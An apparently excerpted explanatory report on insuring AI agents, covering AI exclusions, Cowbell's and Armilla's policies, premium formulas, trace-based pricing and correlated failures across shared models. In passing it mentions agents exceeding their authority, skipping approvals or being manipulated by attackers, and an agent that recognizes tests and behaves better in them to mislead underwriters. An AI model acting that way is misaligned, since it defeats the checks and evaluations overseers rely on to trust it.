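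A good study would also need many agents. If 2% of uncertified agents and 1% of certified ones had a serious incident each year, researchers would need about 2,300 agents in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference within a year. They could learn faster by counting smaller failures, such as payments that a deployer had to reverse. If a large buyer required certification from its suppliers by staggered deadlines assigned at random, researchers could compare agents whose deadline had passed with those whose deadline had not, as Boomhower did with Texas drillers.

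AIUC is in a better position than most to collect such data because it tests the agents, keeps a database of incidents and has access to at least some of the claims. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) describes AIUC's plan to offer safer systems better insurance terms based on their audit results. If the audits measure risk well, agents with better results should have fewer and smaller claims. AIUC or its insurers could publish a comparison of audit results and claims.

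## What does AI insurance cover, and does it reduce harm?

Insurers wrote most of the policies that now cover AI agents before any business used an agent. These policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so insurers may have to pay for losses they never priced. The industry calls this silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that silent cover made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents in March 2026.

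Trout works for AIUC, and two of its founders, Kvist and Dattani, are among the co-authors. AIUC sells separate policies for AI agents, so it gains if businesses decide their ordinary policies are inadequate. Other co-authors work for OpenAI, Anthropic, the insurers QBE and Generali, and the broker Aon, though not all of them endorse every claim. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some people in the industry think the warnings are overstated.

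Silent cover costs a business nothing extra, but the business finds out only after a loss whether the insurer agrees that the policy applies. Insurers dislike silent cover, and many have begun to exclude AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's analysis, explains that the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Generative AI usually means software that produces text or images, but today's agents run on the same kind of model, so an insurer could argue that the exclusion applies to them too.

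The exclusion would make no difference to the furniture maker, because general liability insurance does not normally cover misdirected payments. But it could matter a great deal to an outsider. If an agent that schedules repairs left a dangerous machine running and a visitor was hurt, the visitor could still sue the factory's owner, but the owner might have no insurance to pay the claim.

Some exclusions are much broader. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) describes one from the insurer W.R. Berkley that applies to any claim related to the "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. Fenwick warns that such broad wording can apply to ordinary business activities, and that several policies with different exclusions can leave a loss that none of them covers.

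| Type of policy | What it usually covers | What insurers have changed |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage and advertising injury | Some can now exclude generative AI with a standard form |
| Cyber | Data breaches, ransomware and business interruption | Most are clarifying the wording; some are discussing narrow exclusions |
| Technology and professional liability | Errors in a product or service | Some have added AI cover, others exclude what an AI system produces |
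| Directors' and officers' liability | Claims against a company's managers | Some exclude every claim that involves AI |

Cyber insurance has changed the least, but it fits agents badly. Most cyber policies pay after a security event, such as a hacker or employee gaining unauthorized access, but an agent can cause a loss using access its deployer gave it on purpose. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters story from August, reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording for this reason. QBE says its cyber policies still cover an AI-related event that leads to a conventional cyber incident. Some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber loss.

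According to the story, insurers were mostly clarifying their cyber policies instead of adding exclusions. But in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk, says insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Both accounts may be right, because the broadest exclusions have appeared in directors' and officers' policies, not cyber policies.

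### What Cowbell's policy would pay

Cowbell, a cyber insurer, announced a separate policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents. It goes on sale on January 1, 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). The policy pays after what Cowbell calls an "AI Incident", even without proof that a hacker was involved. Such incidents include an agent going beyond its authority, skipping a required approval, leaking data, giving wrong answers or being manipulated by an attacker, as well as gradual changes in the model's behavior.

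The furniture maker's loss would probably qualify, because its agent broke a rule about whom it could pay. The policy covers money the business cannot recover after an unapproved action or a failed control. If the deductible (the part of a loss the policyholder bears) were $5,000, the furniture maker would receive $35,000. It would not need to show that the provider was at fault, and the provider's liability cap would not reduce the payment.

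After paying a claim, an insurer can normally take over the policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss. But the furniture maker's contract caps the provider's liability at $6,000, so the insurer could recover no more than that. The policy would compensate the furniture maker well but give the provider almost no reason to fix the agent. It could put pressure on the provider only indirectly, if Cowbell charged customers more for using a badly built agent and they switched to another.

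*Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes three examples of claims that Cowbell gave. In the first, an agent pays for canceled orders and pays for other orders twice, and a supplier goes out of business before returning the money. In the second, an agent that quotes prices gets stuck in a loop, starting more and more agents and running up charges. In the third, an agent files tax returns for a bookkeeping firm's clients using old tax rates, and the clients sue the firm. The insurer pays the policyholder in the first two cases, and in the third it pays the firm's legal costs and whatever the firm owes its clients.

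The policy may also pay claims by outsiders for injuries, property damage, discrimination or copyright infringement. But liability insurance pays an outsider only if the policyholder is liable, and the outsider must first know whom to sue. Hugging Face did not know whom to sue for five days. The policy may also cover some fines and punitive damages where the law allows it. Courts and regulators impose these to punish a company for its conduct, so insuring them weakens deterrence without helping the victim.

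Cowbell's announcement did not state a coverage limit or list any exclusions. A low limit would be enough for the furniture maker but could fall far short of a larger firm's losses. Insurance Journal reports that another Cowbell policy, for companies with revenues of $250 million to $1 billion, covers up to $10 million. Armilla, which sells AI liability policies backed by Lloyd's underwriters, covers up to $25 million per company in total. An exclusion for faults in the underlying model is important to look for, because the deployer may be unable to prove that its loss had another cause.

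Cowbell will sell the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means state regulators do not approve the wording or the price. If a non-admitted insurer fails, state guarantee funds usually do not pay its customers' claims.

### Pricing an agent without a record of claims

A car insurer can look up how often drivers of a certain age crash, but an underwriter has no such record for a purchasing agent. Trout and colleagues suggest replacing the missing history with tests. Their formula, slightly simplified, is

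premium = cost of a failure × chance of failure per use × number of uses × adjustments ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The underwriter can estimate the cost of a failure from similar human mistakes, since a payment to the wrong company costs the same whether a person or an agent sends it. It can also hire people to attack the agent and see how much damage they can make it do. To estimate the chance of failure, it runs the agent on realistic tasks and counts the mistakes. It then adjusts for the agent's safeguards, the customer's industry and the risk that many agents fail together.

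Suppose the furniture maker's agent makes 2,000 payments a year, one payment in 20,000 goes to the wrong company, and the average mistake costs $20,000. The expected loss is $2,000 a year. The underwriter takes off 20% because the payment system blocks most unlisted payees, then adds 10% for the industry, and then adds 25% for shared failures, which brings the figure to $2,200. A 12% profit margin brings the premium to $2,500. A real insurer would also add its running costs.

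The weak point in this calculation is the assumed error rate of one in 20,000. If the underwriter tested 1,000 payments and saw no mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000, because an agent with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing every test. At that rate, the same calculation gives a premium of $150,000. To rule out a rate above one in 20,000 with the same confidence, the underwriter would need about 60,000 tests without a mistake. Even then, an agent that recognizes tests and behaves better in them could mislead the underwriter.

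Insurers therefore also assess what they can check directly. Cowbell scores how closely a business monitors its AI tools, how much authority the tools have and what controls govern them. Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, says the company can estimate a model's chance of failure without years of claims data (Thaler, 2025, *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*). He has a commercial interest in saying so, and the company's estimates can only be tested against actual claims.

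Trout and colleagues also want insurers to charge customers by how much they use their agents, as some car insurers charge by the mile. A company that uses an agent to summarize a few documents would then stop subsidizing one that runs hundreds of customer-service agents. Model developers already count every request, so they could supply the figures, though customers might not want an insurer to see them.

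Public data suggests that AI incidents are becoming less common relative to use. AIUC compared an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use from 2023 to 2025. Incidents roughly doubled each year, but use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. AIUC acknowledges that the data is noisy and combines very different kinds of incident. However, the worst losses seem to be growing. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, whereas the solar installer Wolf River Electric is now suing Google for at least $110 million over false claims in its AI search summaries. Rarer but larger losses are harder to price, because a single claim can exceed many years of premiums.

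### Pricing what the agent did

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose setting insurance premiums for each job instead of each product. The same agent is nearly harmless when it reads reports and dangerous when it moves money, so a single premium for all its users will be wrong for most of them. Their method uses the agent's trace, a log of every action it took.

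Software first sorts the actions into types, such as reading, writing, deleting or paying. It then scores each action on five features, including how much damage it could do and how clearly any damage would be the agent's fault. The most important feature is whether anyone can undo the action. This score multiplies the others, so an action that only reads a file adds nothing to the risk. The software combines the scores with the customer's assets and the terms of the policy to estimate the average claim:

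expected claim = p × v × (1 − r) × the average insured part of the loss

Here p is the chance of a claim, v reduces the figure when it is unclear whether the agent caused the loss, and r is the share that the customer agrees to bear. The insured part is the loss above the deductible, up to the limit. Suppose a payment has a 1% chance of causing a $40,000 loss, v is 0.9, r is 10%, the deductible is $5,000 and the limit is $25,000. The loss exceeds the deductible by $35,000, but the limit reduces the insured part to $25,000. The expected claim is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 × $25,000, or about $203.

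Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated jobs. A flat price for every user of a product differed from the expected claim by $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for the trace-based price. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job. When simulated customers could leave, the low-risk ones did, and the flat price rose for those who stayed. This is adverse selection, the same process that may have filled TRUSTe's list with untrustworthy websites.

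The $569 error mainly shows that the price reproduces the researchers' own rules for calculating losses. No insurer has published a set of claims for AI agents, so the researchers calculated the losses themselves, using much the same information that went into the price. Experts accepted 295 of 300 of the resulting labels, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not confirm the dollar amounts. In a separate test on 5,000 logs from real coding agents, the risk score got 0.637 for ranking dangerous runs above safer ones, where guessing would get 0.5.

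Accurate insurance prices did not reduce the worst losses, because a premium only moves a loss from one company to another. Those losses shrank when the software used the log to stop an agent for review before a risky action. On 1,000 real coding logs, this cut the average loss in the worst 5% of runs by 72%, to about $3,100. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same result but had to review 51.3% of the runs, compared with 18.8% for the software. These dollar figures also come from the researchers' rules.

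A start-up called Harbor plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that can block a payment does not have to wait for a higher premium to make a provider change its behavior.

Xu and colleagues think their method works only for an agent with a defined job and limited permissions. An insurer cannot learn much from the record of an agent that might do anything, because its logs are not comparable. Sureties reached a similar conclusion about vague promises.

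### Do insured companies take more care?

*Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, makes the optimistic case that insurers can regulate conduct, sometimes better than governments. An insurer handles thousands of claims, so it can learn which precautions work. It can then charge careless customers more, refuse to cover the worst ones and advise the others on safety. Unlike a government inspector, it also has to pay when it gets this wrong.

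Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz disagreed in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), arguing that insurers often have little reason to invest in their customers' safety. If an insurer with 5% of the market spent $1 million to find a safeguard that saved the whole industry $10 million a year in claims, its own claims would fall by only $500,000 a year. Its rivals could copy the safeguard for free, and competition may soon force it to pass its savings on to customers. Raising premiums would often be easier than reducing the risk.

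Trout and colleagues accept much of this argument, although they want insurers to do more. They point out that insurers see little value in paying for shared incident data and safety standards, and that a company entering a new market earns more by keeping its data private. They hope the industry will cooperate, but expect that most insurers won't by default.

Some of the best evidence on whether insurance reduces harm comes from gas stations. US owners of underground fuel tanks have to show that they can pay for leaks, which can contaminate drinking water. Most states helped them by setting up funds that paid for cleanups out of flat fees or fuel taxes. An owner with an old steel tank typically paid no more than one with a new double-walled tank, so replacing an old tank usually didn't lower an owner's payments.

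Haitao Yin, Alexander Pfaff and Howard Kunreuther argued in 2011 that compulsory insurance can succeed here where other policies fail. Fines do not deter a station that cannot pay them, and regulators cannot inspect every station often enough to enforce safety rules. An insurer can charge the owner of a risky tank before it leaks.

Yin and Kunreuther tested this idea in another 2011 study, with Matthew White. After Michigan's state fund ran short of money in the mid-1990s, owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for older and riskier tanks. Compared with neighboring states that kept their funds, the change reduced leaks by more than 20%, preventing over 3,000 in eight years. Owners closed or replaced many high-risk tanks before they leaked.

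The comparison with other states makes this much better evidence than a fall in accidents after insurers became involved. But it comes from a single state. It also compares two kinds of cover, so it shows that insurance works better with risk-based prices than with flat ones, but not that insured stations are safer than stations that would have to pay for their own leaks.

Trout and colleagues also give an encouraging example from US malpractice insurance. Insurers and anesthesiologists studied past claims together and recommended safer practices, and doctors who adopted them paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths from anesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Insurers deserve some of the credit, but equipment and training also improved, and nobody can say how many deaths the lower premiums prevented.

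Cyber insurance is the less encouraging precedent. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), by RAND researcher Sasha Romanosky and colleagues, examined US insurers' policies and pricing rules. Many insurers charged a flat rate or based the price on general facts such as a company's revenue and industry. Only the more sophisticated ones adjusted the price for security measures. A company could therefore improve its security and see no change in its premium, much like the owner of a new fuel tank under a state fund.

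After ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, many cyber insurers refused to cover companies that lacked basic protections, such as a second login step. This probably made some customers safer, but there is little evidence that insured companies suffer fewer attacks than similar uninsured ones. A 2023 study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organization, found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay ransoms, though critics have accused cyber insurance of encouraging payment.

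For now, insuring AI agents is more like insuring computer security than insuring fuel tanks. A tank stays the same for years, and an insurer can check its age and material. An agent may run on a new model next month, and attackers keep looking for new ways to manipulate it. Kenneally says that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. If she is right, insurers can't just reuse the checks they learned after 2020. But the figure supports her company's sales pitch and depends on which incidents she counted.

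The comparison with tanks fits some narrow safeguards well, such as a payment system that rejects unlisted payees, because an insurer can check them easily. Logs also give insurers a detailed record of what an agent did, which they rarely have for an employee. Insurance will probably reduce simple, checkable mistakes first. It is less likely to improve how developers train their models, because a deployer's insurer has no contract with the developer.

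### When 1,000 agents fail together

An insurer makes losses predictable by covering many customers whose losses have separate causes. Suppose it covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss in a given year. Its expected loss is 1,000 × 1% × $1 million, or $10 million a year.

If the agents fail independently, about ten will fail in a typical year, and 15 or 16 might fail in a bad one. A fund of $19 million would cover 19 failures, which is enough in at least 199 years out of 200, the standard that the European Union sets for insurers.

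Suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same model and fail only when the model does. Each agent still has a 1% chance of failure, and the expected loss is still $10 million. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

| | Agents fail independently | Agents fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss in a typical year | About $10 million | $0 |
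| Fund needed to survive 199 years in 200 | $19 million | $1 billion |
| Premium per agent, including the cost of the fund | About $10,500 | About $69,400 |

The last row assumes that the insurer's investors want an extra 6% a year on the money they have to keep available beyond the expected loss. On that assumption, cover costs more than six times as much even though the average agent is no more dangerous. An insurer that ignored the connection would charge $10,500, earn excellent profits for many years and then go bankrupt when its customers needed it. Nobody could tell from its good early results which of the two columns it was in.

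Real agents fall between these extremes, because some mistakes come from the model and others from an agent's own instructions or data. Xu and colleagues show that selling more policies cannot remove the shared part of the risk. If half of each agent's 1% risk came from the shared model, the insurer's yearly losses would typically vary by about $70,000 per policy whether it insured 1,000 agents or 100,000. If the agents failed independently, losses would vary by about $3,100 per policy for 1,000 agents and $310 for 100,000.

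The shared part could be large, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for over 80% of the market for models that businesses build on, according to Trout and colleagues. Ordinary software has already caused a loss of this kind. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, causing an estimated $10 billion in damage, according to Afroze.

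Trout and colleagues think the most workable solution today is for insurers to exclude losses caused by the underlying model. This protects the insurer but removes cover for what may be the deployer's biggest risk. It also causes disputes over what caused a loss. If the furniture maker's agent confused two companies with similar names, the model may have misread the name, or the provider may have given the agent an outdated list. Without good logs, there may be no way to tell which happened, and the furniture maker could wait months for an answer.

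The payout can also depend a lot on whether the policy treats many failures as one event. Suppose a faulty update makes a provider's agent send $40,000 to the wrong company for each of 200 customers, and the provider is liable for the full $8 million. Its policy has a deductible of $50,000 and a limit of $5 million for each event. If the 200 payments are one event, the insurer pays $5 million. If they are 200 separate events, each loss is smaller than the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. Insurers fought over the same question after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the two World Trade Center towers was one event or two.

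### Harm beyond any provider's assets

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI disasters that cost up to about $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones, such as an attack with an AI-designed disease. No AI company could pay for the harm from a disaster that large either, so without another arrangement the victims would bear most of it.

One option is a catastrophe bond, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Suppose a developer issues $500 million of these bonds. Investors hand over the money, a trustee holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays the investors a high rate of interest. If a defined disaster happens within three years, the money goes to the victims. Otherwise the investors get it back. Because the money is set aside from the start, payment doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent. Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini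 (2026) have proposed such bonds for AI, called AI Risk Bonds.

Investors may be unable to price a disaster that has never happened. Hurricane bonds rely on more than a century of weather records, and nothing similar exists for AI. But insurers have priced new dangers before. Trout and colleagues say that nuclear insurers' prices were remarkably accurate by the 1970s despite very little data. Investors can also ask for more interest when they are unsure, but if they added ten percentage points for every developer, the careful ones would gain nothing from being careful. Investors may find it easier to judge which of two developers is safer than to estimate either one's chance of disaster, and that could be enough to give the safer one a lower rate.

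Developers could also insure each other through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Shipowners have done this since 1855. Afroze reports that their mutuals now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, share claims above $10 million with each other and buy outside cover of up to $3.1 billion for a single claim. She proposes similar compulsory pools for companies that sell or use AI in finance, health care and hiring.

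US nuclear power combines several of these ideas. Operators buy about $500 million of liability insurance for each reactor site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. They also have a mutual insurer that covers their own property and an industry body that inspects their plants. Operators with good safety reports pay less for insurance. Trout and colleagues note that serious incidents have declined sharply since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

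The precedent has limits. The United States has more than 90 reactors to share the cost of an accident, but only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models. These companies compete much more fiercely than electric utilities do, and they might refuse to let rivals inspect their work. Even $16 billion would cover only a small part of the hypothetical $100 billion disaster that Trout and colleagues describe.

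Only a government could pay for losses beyond that. After September 11, insurers stopped covering terrorism, construction projects stalled, and the US government agreed to share future losses. A similar promise for AI could keep insurance available after a disaster but also encourage developers to take more risk, since taxpayers would bear the largest losses. The government could charge each developer for the promise according to its safety record, instead of repeating the fuel-tank funds' mistake of charging everyone the same.
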